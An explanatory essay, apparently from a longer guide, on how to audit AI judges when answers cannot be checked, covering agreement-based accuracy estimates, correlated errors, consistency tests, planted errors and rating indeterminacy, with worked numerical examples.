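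Letting experts decide what an outcome is worth is more reasonable when the outcome arrives too late, happens too rarely or measures only part of the goal. They should decide which events count and how long to follow patients before they know the result, because otherwise they can explain away any result they dislike. Their authority also has limits, since a doctor knows how often a drug causes drowsiness, but the patient is the better judge of whether less pain is worth the drowsiness.

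### What a survey can settle about norms

Moral questions rarely have an outcome that can be checked later, and people are reluctant to defer to experts about them. An auditor can instead measure which conduct people accept. Like a price, this depends on the population's attitudes but not on what a judge or a panel believes those attitudes are.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate a behavior is in a given place, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 combinations of behavior and place had about 40 ratings from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions of the average ratings were closer than any single participant's ratings. The participants were giving their own views rather than trying to guess the average, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds.

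Some errors were large. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because people pictured a prayer book rather than a novel. Strimling and colleagues found that the errors of different models were correlated, so a panel of models could have agreed on a rating that the survey showed was wrong.

A survey of one country is also a poor guide to others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For a typical situation, their estimates correlated at only 0.23 to 0.33 with the societies' ratings. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behavior such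 as talking.

Asking the models in the local language helped only a little. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia received the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic. An auditor who tested an AI judge of manners only on the American ratings might approve it for use in Algiers, where it could perform much worse. The international survey is limited because most participants were students, although mentioning students in the prompt barely improved GPT-5's estimates.

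### Whether the population is right

A survey in a society that accepted slavery could have recorded that acceptance perfectly, and a judge that called slavery wrong would have failed an audit against the survey. The judge would have been mistaken if its task was to predict opinion. If its task was to say what is right, whether it was mistaken depends partly on whether moral questions have answers independent of people's attitudes, which philosophers dispute.

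Moral realists hold that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of these claims are true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005). Many add that these facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. If so, a whole population can be wrong, and its opinion is at most evidence about the right verdict. But realism doesn't give the auditor any labels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* notes that nobody can display a moral fact the way one could display a plant.

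Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments don't aim at truth. On one version, calling theft wrong just expresses disapproval. Error theorists think that moral claims do aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist regards claims about God. On either view, there can be no gold label for what is right. An auditor could still test whether the judge is consistent, whether it follows the policy its operator chose, and whether its factual premises are true. Testing the premises is also useful to realists, some of whom trace much moral disagreement to disagreement about ordinary facts.

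The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that, for constructivists, moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The reference would then be this idealized agreement, not an opinion poll. People who had heard the evidence and argued both sides might come closer to it than people who rate situations online in a few seconds, but nobody could measure how close.

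Surveys matter most to moral relativists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes their view as holding that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. "Polygamy is wrong" could be true relative to one society and false relative to another, so the auditor has to choose which group's standards to use. If a Swedish user asks about a polygamous wedding in Algeria, some relativists would apply the standards of the person judging and others those of the people judged. Even a survey of the right group might not settle the question, since most of its members could misapply the group's own standards.

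In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 62.1% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. This result also shows what a group believes but doesn't settle whether they are right.

An auditor can avoid part of the dispute by testing whether a judge applies a stated principle correctly. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish this from predicting a population's judgments, and show that a model can do either without the other. A judge might match public opinion on every case but give reasons that don't support its verdicts, or it might reason flawlessly from a principle that most people reject. Sensitivity to harm doesn't settle the verdict either, because a utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total.

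Specialists can say whether a verdict follows from a moral theory even if they think the theory is false, so this kind of audit doesn't require agreement on which theory is true. But Kierans and colleagues found no broadly usable set of specialist labels, and each existing benchmark uses its own version of the theories. A judge could pass one test of utilitarian reasoning and fail another, with no common standard for deciding which test was better. Whoever deploys the judge must still decide which principle it should apply.

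## Auditing when a right answer exists but cannot be checked

Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can check. Suppose a chatbot reads hospital records from the 1960s and says which patients had pneumonia, and an AI judge passes or fails its answers. Each patient either had pneumonia or didn't, but no X-rays survive, and a panel of doctors would have only the same brief notes as the judge.

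An auditor can still compare several judges with one another, look for contradictions in a judge's verdicts, plant errors for the judge to find, or assume that the judge is as accurate on these tasks as on tasks with known answers. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

Walter and Irwig warn that treating the most senior doctor, or the strongest model, as always right biases the estimates of everyone else's error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate every observer's error rates together when the patient's true condition is unknown.

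The simplest case has three judges that pass or fail each answer. Suppose each judge is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones, and the judges' errors are independent. If two of them have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they agree as often as a judge and a reference with independent errors would:

p₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Now let b = 2a − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. The formula becomes:

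2p₁₂ − 1 = b₁ × b₂

The other two pairs give b₁ × b₃ and b₂ × b₃. Multiplying the two products that contain b₁ and dividing by the third leaves b₁ squared, so:

b₁ = √[(2p₁₂ − 1)(2p₁₃ − 1) / (2p₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then b₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Judge 1 has the highest accuracy because it agrees with both of the others more often than they agree with each other.

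The estimate is noisy. With 1,000 items, the margin of error for judge 1's estimated accuracy is about 5 percentage points either way, about what 145 items with known answers would give. Since verdicts cost little, an auditor can usually make up for the noise by using more items.

Agreement rates alone cannot show whether judges do better or worse than chance. Judges that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree as often as judges that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the auditor has to assume that most of the judges do better than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail on questions where a mistaken belief is widespread. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the auditor can reverse its verdicts. However, the auditor needs labels to know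 which of the two a judge is, and so whether to reverse its verdicts.

Dawid and Skene's full model lets a judge's accuracy depend on the true answer. The documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, lists three sets of unknowns: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how often each judge gives each response to items of each true category. A computer can start by treating the majority verdicts as correct and estimating each judge's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to revise its estimate of each item's true category, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

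With three judges and two possible verdicts, the model has seven unknowns: the share of good answers, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge. The data also provide seven numbers, because there are eight possible patterns of verdicts and their shares must add up to 1. That leaves none to test whether the judges' errors are independent. A fourth judge raises the count to nine unknowns and fifteen numbers, which makes a partial test possible. But if all four judges have the same bias, the model can fit well while its estimates of the right answers reflect that bias.

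### What shared errors do to the estimate

Now suppose judges 1 and 2 are wrong together on 7% of items, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. They then agree on 84% of items, although neither has become more accurate. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.42, the average that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports for pairs of leading models from different companies. The table shows the formula's results for this case and for the case where all three pairs of judges have this correlation.

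| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if judges 1 and 2 share errors | Estimate if all three share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97.6% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% | 91% |
| 3 | 70% | 67% | 83% |

In the first case, only judge 3 has independent errors, and only its estimate falls. In the second case, judges 1 and 2 look equally good, although judge 2 makes twice as many errors. The agreement rates don't reveal the problem in either case.

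An auditor might try to avoid shared errors by combining judges of different strength. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, but those of two small models had a correlation of 0.20, which is enough to make the accuracy estimates badly wrong. On RewardBench, the three leading models from different companies were right 92% of the time and the small ones 66%. For a panel of one leading model and two small ones, the formula applied to these figures gives estimates of 79% for the leading model and 77% for the small ones. When weak judges' errors are independent, they agree only slightly more often than chance, so a few shared mistakes account for much of their agreement.

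Kohli tested Dawid and Skene's method on nine judges that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors were independent, their majority vote would be about 94% accurate, but it was 72% accurate, about the same as the best single judge. Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of gaps like this between expected and actual accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%.

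Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most. But without the human labels, an auditor would have counted most of the unanimous mistakes as successes.

Judges built in different ways may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Part of this may come from conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric left out, since most of the judges gave lower marks than people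 did. Either way, an auditor with no labels could mistake the judges' agreement for accuracy.

### Refinements from 2026

On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's model needs 25 probabilities for each judge, and a few hundred items are too few to estimate them reliably. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces this to five numbers per judge for each criterion: one for how sharply the judge's ratings follow an item's quality, and four for the judge's cutoffs between scores. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other methods Ahn compared. But it still assumes that judges' ratings are independent once an item's quality is fixed, and that every judge tends to rate better items higher.

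*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops the independence assumption. Its model has one hidden factor for quality and others for influences that several judges share, such as a bias toward long answers. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. By default, the method treats the factor that explains most of the variation the judges share as quality, so if all the judges respond more strongly to length than to accuracy, it will treat length as quality. Where that seems possible, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a few human-rated examples, but nobody can supply these for the pneumonia records.

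### Contradictions

If a judge contradicts itself when the order of the answers is swapped or the question is repeated, or if its preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), at least one of its verdicts must be wrong.

Feng and colleagues had thirteen judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, in every pairing and in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, six models of very different strength wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge, but swapping the order still led it to contradict itself on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%. (The paper's abstract gives "nearly a quarter" for both models on hard cases, which doesn't match its own table for GPT-5-Chat.)

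Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to form a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, the average was 4.1, so at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. Nearly all of these changes come from pairs judged inconsistently when the order was swapped. These make up a quarter of the 15 pairs, or 3.75, and each needs at least one change, so cycles add only about 0.3.

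The true error rate could be far higher than 14%, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would never contradict itself. Feng and colleagues found a strong link between consistency and accuracy (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89), which is only limited reassurance. Their judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a weak model is likely to do badly on any test, so the link is a poor guide to which of two strong judges is more accurate.

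Making a judge more consistent also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Feng and colleagues had judges write criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, contradictions after a swap fell by 16%, but criteria that reward the wrong thing could have the same effect. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had Jev rate 16 news summaries at a time and averaged its scores over eight orders. Its rank correlation with experts rose from 0.587 to 0.647, so order effects explained only a small part of the difference between Jev and the experts.

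Feng and colleagues also tested people and concluded that human labels are a fragile standard, because the verdicts conflicted on 33% of the hard pairs. But different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between raters and isn't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%.

Contradictions can also show which verdicts should be rechecked. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each verdict from a panel of AI judges a risk score. The score rises if the panel is divided, if a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, or if the verdicts shift when the answer order or the marking instructions change. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority was wrong on 34% of items overall, but on only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. One unanimous but wrong verdict received a high risk score because it shifted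 so much when the answer order changed.

Most of that improvement doesn't depend on swapping answers. Ranking the items by the uncertainty of Dawid and Skene's model, which uses only the original verdicts, already lowered the error rate to 22%. Ba and colleagues also warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict if the judges share biases.

### Screening judges for a dental coach

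DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tried to choose a judge before any expert had graded anything. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, making three versions of each with different amounts of training data. All six versions responded to the same 200 scenarios, and five AI judges scored the 1,200 responses on seven qualities, including correctness, safety and whether the response contained invented claims. Experts could check the coaches' responses, but their time is scarce, so the aim was to send them only the most promising judge and coach.

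Three of the judges were open models that a university can run itself, and two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each quality, an open judge passed if its rank correlation with the commercial judges was not detectably lower than the correlation between those two. DeShong and colleagues kept only the open judges that passed for at least four of the seven qualities. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it each passed for six, but Granite-4.2-30B passed for only one and was dropped. They found no judge that clearly favored models from its own family.

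The standard for passing was low on some qualities. The two commercial judges had a correlation of 0.58 on correctness but only 0.34 on safety, so an open judge could differ widely from both on safety and still pass. Failing to detect a difference also doesn't show that there is none. Gemma passed on relevance, but the confidence interval allows for a correlation up to 0.36 lower than the commercial judges'.

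A more basic problem is that the rule rewards similarity. An open judge that was right wherever both commercial judges were wrong would have looked worse for it. When scoring correctness, all five judges also saw a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 5 that no expert had checked. A mistake in that answer could have led all five to mark down a correct response. DeShong and colleagues say that the screening doesn't validate any judge and that only independent expert grading can do so.

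The judges scored each response once and on its own, so the study has no repeated runs or swapped orders, but it still found disagreements that experts could usefully settle. GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 121 of the 400 responses from the fully trained coaches, and in 39 of those it was the only one of the five judges to do so. Either it noticed what the other four missed or it raised false alarms. DeShong and colleagues plan to include these cases in the expert review, which is a better use of the experts' time than a purely random sample for deciding how far to trust GPT-6.1 Sol.

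The judges couldn't separate the two coaches on correctness. No judge's average scores for the two differed by more than 0.04, but the judges' averages for the same responses from one coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95.

### Planted errors

One of the dental coaches reached the length limit in 35 responses, nearly always after adding repeated, unrelated or invented text to its feedback. A good judge should notice this without an expert's help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the coach's other responses an average relevance score of 0.98 and these 0.44, but Granite's average only fell from 0.99 to 0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the overlong responses slightly higher for completeness. DeShong and colleagues count this as a failure, which is debatable because the feedback may have been complete before the extra text began.

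An auditor can change a dose, a date or a conclusion in an answer and check whether the judge detects the error. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the original answer was right, because the judge should prefer it as long as the change made the answer worse. Occasionally a change will correct a mistake by accident. The test must also include unchanged answers, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

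Software engineers have long used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain:

real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found

Experts can often confirm an error even when nobody could certify the whole answer as correct. Suppose a judge finds 80 of 100 planted errors and also reports 40 real ones, which experts confirm. If the judge finds real errors as easily as planted ones, there are about 50 real errors in total and it missed about 10. If it is only half as likely to find a real error, there are about 100 and it missed about 60.

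The audit's usefulness therefore depends on how closely planted errors resemble real ones, and there are good reasons to expect a difference. A planted error usually contradicts what a language model has learned, whereas a model that makes a real error will often accept the same error as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did much worse on JudgeBench pairs made from its own answers. If the judge shares the chatbot's misconceptions, an audit with planted errors will overestimate how well it detects real ones.

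Planted errors can also be harder to detect than real ones. LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers, many with a wrong answer written to look better than the right one. The majority verdict of Ba and colleagues' five judges was wrong on 37% of these pairs, compared with 21% on another benchmark, LLMEval². The two sets differ in other ways, but a judge that fails on deliberately misleading answers may be adequate for ordinary ones.

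The result of an audit also depends on the kind of error planted. Wu and Aji's raters penalized short answers and bad grammar more than false statements, so they would have looked more careful in an audit that planted spelling mistakes than in one that planted false facts. An auditor should report the share of errors caught separately for each kind, because nobody knows how common each kind is among real errors.

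*Agreement Overstates Evidence* provides indirect evidence that artificial faults can mislead. In its experiments, researchers planted errors in the judges' verdicts, not in the answers, so that several judges failed together. Special voting rules helped in some of these cases. The researchers then trained a program to choose the best voting rule and applied it to eight sets of real factual claims with human labels. The program chose a plain majority vote every time, so the patterns that made the special rules useful were apparently absent or too weak to matter.

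An auditor can make planted errors more realistic by collecting mistakes that experts have found in similar answers and inserting them into new ones. The auditor should also check that the edits leave no trace in the style. If another model can pick out the altered answers without seeing the questions, the judge may be reacting to clumsy editing. But the collection will miss errors that experts have never noticed, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about when nobody can check the answers.

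### Carrying over accuracy from checkable tasks

The last method is to measure a judge's accuracy on mathematics or code and assume that it is about as accurate elsewhere. This assumption has some merit because skills such as following a long argument or noticing a contradiction are useful in any subject, and a judge that always prefers the first answer in mathematics will probably do so in history too.

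A judge's accuracy on one benchmark doesn't carry over well to another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the three leading models averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench but only 71% on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where answers are compared for safety. Five small open models went from 66% to 65%, so the leading models' advantage shrank from 26 points to 6.

Noisy labels in PKU-SafeRLHF can't be the whole explanation. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random and the judges were otherwise as accurate as before, the leading models would indeed score 71%, but the small ones would drop to 58%. The leading models were still ahead, so an auditor could have relied on RewardBench to choose a judge, but using it to predict the number of errors would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of more than three.

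Rao and Callison-Burch's results vary even more. Jev matched the human labels on 81% of chemistry answers but on only 13% of essays by language learners. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the chemistry criteria have two possible verdicts and the essay scale has more, so it is better to compare Jev with a human rater on each task. On the essays, a single rater matched the other raters' average 51% of the time, compared with Jev's 13%. On long answers to everyday questions, Jev did better than a single rater, with 69% against 55%. That result may have little to do with judging, because a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%.

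The ranking of judges can also change between benchmarks, as it did in Norman and colleagues' study. Ahn notes that the most reliable judge of one quality can be among the least reliable judges of another. In Feng and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.1 was the second most consistent of thirteen judges on hard mathematics pairs, where swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 21% of pairs. It was the least consistent on answers to precise instructions, such as a required format, where swapping changed its verdict on 59%.

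The ranking of the thirteen judges by consistency on hard pairs varies by subject. The rank correlation is about 0.27 between mathematics and precise instructions, 0.65 between mathematics and factual accuracy, and 0.91 between factual accuracy and staying on topic. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, and come from only thirteen judges, but they suggest that mathematics, which has some of the best answer keys, may be a poor stand-in for other subjects. One possible reason is that developers train models heavily on problems that a program can check, so a model can become much better at mathematics than at anything else.

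The rankings of the best and worst judges varied less across subjects than those in the middle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge in four of the five subjects, and Llama 3.1 8B was last in three. A very poor result on checkable tasks is therefore a fair reason to reject a judge, but a good result only justifies further testing.

The best checkable task is as close as possible to the real one. For the pneumonia records, an auditor could take recent patients who had a chest X-ray, remove the X-ray report and anything written after it, and have the judge mark the chatbot's answers from the remaining notes. The X-ray then provides the label. The match isn't perfect, because modern notes are longer and use different terms. Doctors also order X-rays mainly when they suspect something is wrong, so these patients would include fewer of the mild cases found in the old records.

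## Auditing when no single verdict is right

Each patient in the old hospital records either had pneumonia or didn't, even if nobody can find out now. Other questions have no single right answer. Suppose a website uses an AI judge to decide whether jokes are offensive, and an auditor asks 20 people to label the same jokes. One joke is about a priest who gets drunk at a wedding, and the instructions don't say whose offense counts. A rater may think many devout Catholics would take offense but most other readers wouldn't, so she could defend either label.

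Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the lack of a single right verdict "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the instructions leave out context such as the audience, from vagueness, where they don't define a concept well. For example, "offensive" is vague if nobody has said whether mild embarrassment counts.

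Rater error differs from disagreement in which both labels can be defended, because a rater who misreads the punchline and labels the joke offensive will withdraw the label once she notices. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found plain errors in an older dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Of 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, only 652 were. The Court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it had never decided whether there was a violation. Those labels are wrong under any reading of the instructions, so an auditor should correct them instead of treating them as another point of view.

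### What a forced choice hides

Most audits ask each rater for one label per item, which is a forced choice. They could instead ask for every label that could reasonably apply, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. Suppose that 4 of the 20 raters accept only "offensive" for the joke about the priest, 10 accept only "not offensive", and 6 accept both. Then 50% accept "offensive" and 80% accept "not offensive". Under forced choice, if the six who accept both split evenly, 35% pick "offensive" and 65% pick "not offensive".

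These votes don't show that anyone was undecided, because seven people who accept only "offensive" and thirteen who accept only "not offensive" would produce the same votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people choose, nobody can work out from forced choices which labels raters accept, even with more raters, unless the instructions say what to do when several labels apply.

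Now suppose the auditor has to choose between two judges, and asks each of them about the joke many times, with both kinds of instructions:

| | Picks "offensive" when forced | Accepts "offensive" | Accepts "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge A | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Judge B | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Judge A never accepts both labels. Judge B accepts the same labels as people do, but when forced to choose, it chooses "offensive" whenever it would accept both. The auditor calculates each judge's error by squaring its difference from the human figure for each label and adding the two squares. With forced choices, A's error is 0 and B's is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. With sets, A's error is 0.045 and B's is 0. If the other jokes are similar, an auditor will select A using forced choices but B using sets.

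The difference matters to the website. If it serves children, it might remove every joke for which at least 40% of people would accept the label "offensive". By that rule it should remove this joke, which it would do if it relied on B's sets but not if it relied on A's. A comedy site for adults might choose a much higher threshold. Guerdan and colleagues prefer sets because whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat doubtful cases, whereas in a forced choice each rater makes that decision and it isn't recorded.

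### Eleven rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues compared the two kinds of audit on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected by standard audits performed up to 31% worse than those selected with sets. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eight models, the maximum was 30%, on the toxicity task. With forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. With sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which texts to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

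The choice of method doesn't always change which judge is selected. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also best estimated how often people would give a particular label. But for the fluency of summaries, the standard method selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

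Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human sets in these experiments because the people in the datasets had made only forced choices. They assumed that some share of those who had picked "not toxic", for example, would also have accepted "toxic", and repeated the analysis for different shares. They took the range of shares from the judges, which had given both forced choices and sets. When a judge called a summary "not fluent", the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ran from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. People may accept both answers more or less often than the judges did. The 31% therefore illustrates how badly a standard audit can go wrong and is not an estimate of the usual error.

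### Removing the doubt

The easiest remedy is to write better instructions. The website can say that a joke is offensive if it would offend the site's regular readers, or it can add a third label, "depends on the audience", and tell raters to use it whenever both of the other labels apply. For auditors who already have forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest also collecting sets for a small part of the data. In their simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to select judges almost as good as those selected with sets for every item. Raters need more effort to give sets, because they have to consider every option instead of stopping at the first one that fits.

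A good definition can take a lot of work. Namazov and colleagues studied software that highlights passages in a case to explain why a model predicts a violation of human rights. Four legal experts had to define when a passage "supports" a violation. They labelled three cases separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then did the same in three more rounds with nine further cases. When they then labelled new passages, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for one highlighting method and 0.53 for the other. These values are respectable for such lopsided labels (the majority rejected 94% of the passages).

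The same study audited AI judges on a vaguer question, whether all the highlighted passages together were sufficient to conclude that a violation had occurred. One expert answered it for 30 documents. The best of three judges, Llama 3.1 70B, had a kappa of 0.40 with this expert (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Another expert might have required more evidence, or less. With only one expert's labels, an auditor can't tell whether a judge that disagrees is wrong or just has a different threshold.

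### Comparing distributions

If only forced choices exist, an auditor can still keep all the votes instead of reducing them to a majority label. A judge then does well if it gives each label about as often as people do. One common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the labels:

divergence = Σ h × ln(h / j)

Here h is the share of people who chose a label and j is the share of the judge's answers that gave it. For the joke about the priest, a judge that labels it "offensive" 35% of the time, as people did, has a divergence of 0. The divergence is 0.05 for a judge that does so 50% of the time and 0.97 for one that does so 1% of the time. This last judge would look almost perfect if it were scored against the majority label, "not offensive", because it would match that label 99% of the time.

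In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, this measure selected better judges than any other based on forced choices. It worked nearly as well as using sets until the chance that people would also have accepted the label they rejected reached about 20 to 30%. Swapping h and j in the formula gave worse results.

This method needs many raters for each item. If 35% of 20 raters choose a label, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 takes nearly 90 raters. Expert panels are rarely that large, and most cases in HealthBench had only two physicians. The auditor also has to run the judge on each item many times. If a label that some people chose never appears in those runs, the divergence is infinite unless the auditor adds a small correction. Careless votes also count as much as considered ones, so a judge can score better by reproducing people's mistakes.

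### One audit for each school of thought

When experts disagree because they hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, an auditor can compare the judge with each school of thought separately. The judge might agree well with clinicians who put safety first and poorly with those who care most about warmth. A hospital can then choose a judge that fits its own policy, which it couldn't do from a single average.

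How often an AI judge agrees with an expert can vary widely from one expert to the next. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used scores that nine experts had given to AI-written business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored the same proposals, it gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another 2% of the time.

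Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to legitimate diversity among professionals. Some surely do come from that, but experts can also agree about a proposal and use the scale differently. After training on a few of the second expert's scores, the model matched that expert 29% of the time, but it may have learned little more than how high that expert usually scores.

The same doubt applies to the results for single qualities. The adapted models matched the experts' scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that innovativeness is harder because it takes outside knowledge and value judgments. But market size also takes outside knowledge, and the models matched the experts on it 34% of the time. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time, so a rate of 4% suggests that the models were using the wrong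 part of the scale.

An auditor who wants to separate schools from individual habits needs several experts from each school, which multiplies the cost. Someone also has to decide what the schools are, and asking the experts may not settle this, because people can't always describe their own standards. When Lin and colleagues adapted the model with a description of each expert's background, adding the expert's stated criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. The criteria may have been rationalizations, since the experts wrote them after scoring the proposals. Such a small model may also have used them poorly.

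Experts' standards may also change over time. Some of the experts rescored a set of proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their scores. A shift from 3 to 4 could be a slip, a change of mind, or a choice between two scores that the expert would have accepted both times. Asking experts for every score they find acceptable each time would help distinguish these explanations.

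### Only the items on which experts agree

The simplest alternative is to drop the items that divide the experts. *Selective Reception* (Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2026) did this in one of its checks. It studied how later writers interpreted Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi whose Bible commentary hints at mystical teachings without explaining them. Language models turned 385 passages into networks of concepts linked by named relations, such as "symbolizes" or "corresponds to". An AI judge then checked these relations against the texts.

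Two scholars of the tradition separately reviewed 147 of the relations. Their kappa on whether a relation was correct was only 0.18. Miller and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the material, not careless work. For example, it is a matter of interpretation whether a writer identifies a divine attribute with one of the ten divine powers of Jewish mysticism or only associates the two.

A low kappa can't prove this, because two careless readers would also agree weakly. The kinds of relation the scholars rejected give it some support. They marked 44% of the "symbolizes" relations as wrong, but only 12% of those with the vaguer name "associated with". If carelessness were the main problem, the two figures would probably be closer. Asking each scholar for every acceptable name would have been a more direct test.

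The scholars agreed with each other on 60 of 147 relations. (Agreement here probably means more than giving the same yes or no, because two people who agreed that rarely on yes-or-no verdicts couldn't have a kappa above about 0.12.) On these 60 relations, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.35 with the scholars. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave all the quality scores in the study, had a kappa of 0.04. Miller and colleagues therefore use those scores only to compare systems, and concede that even these comparisons may be unfair to some systems.

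Testing a judge on the agreed items can expose a weak one, but it leaves out the contested items, which here made up more than half of the sample and probably included much of what makes the commentaries interesting. A judge that does well on the agreed items may still do poorly on the harder cases that come up in use.

Some of the agreement is also luck. Suppose two experts know the right answer to 20 items out of 100 and pick at random on the other 80, where either verdict is defensible. They will agree on all 20 clear items and about 40 of the others. If the auditor uses those 60 items as the reference, a judge that gets every clear item right and also picks at random on the rest will match only about 40 of the labels. The auditor would measure its accuracy as about 67%, even though it made no mistakes.

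Miller and colleagues also compared judges with each scholar separately, and accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 depending on which scholar supplied the labels. They recommend measuring how much the experts disagree and seeing where the model falls within that range. This is less misleading than reporting accuracy against one scholar, but a model can easily meet this relative standard when experts agree so little.

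### Whether a bad judge can hide

Accepting several verdicts also raises a bad judge's score. Suppose both labels are acceptable for 90 jokes out of 100. A judge that picks labels by coin toss will be wrong on about 5 of the other 10, so about 95% of its verdicts will be acceptable.

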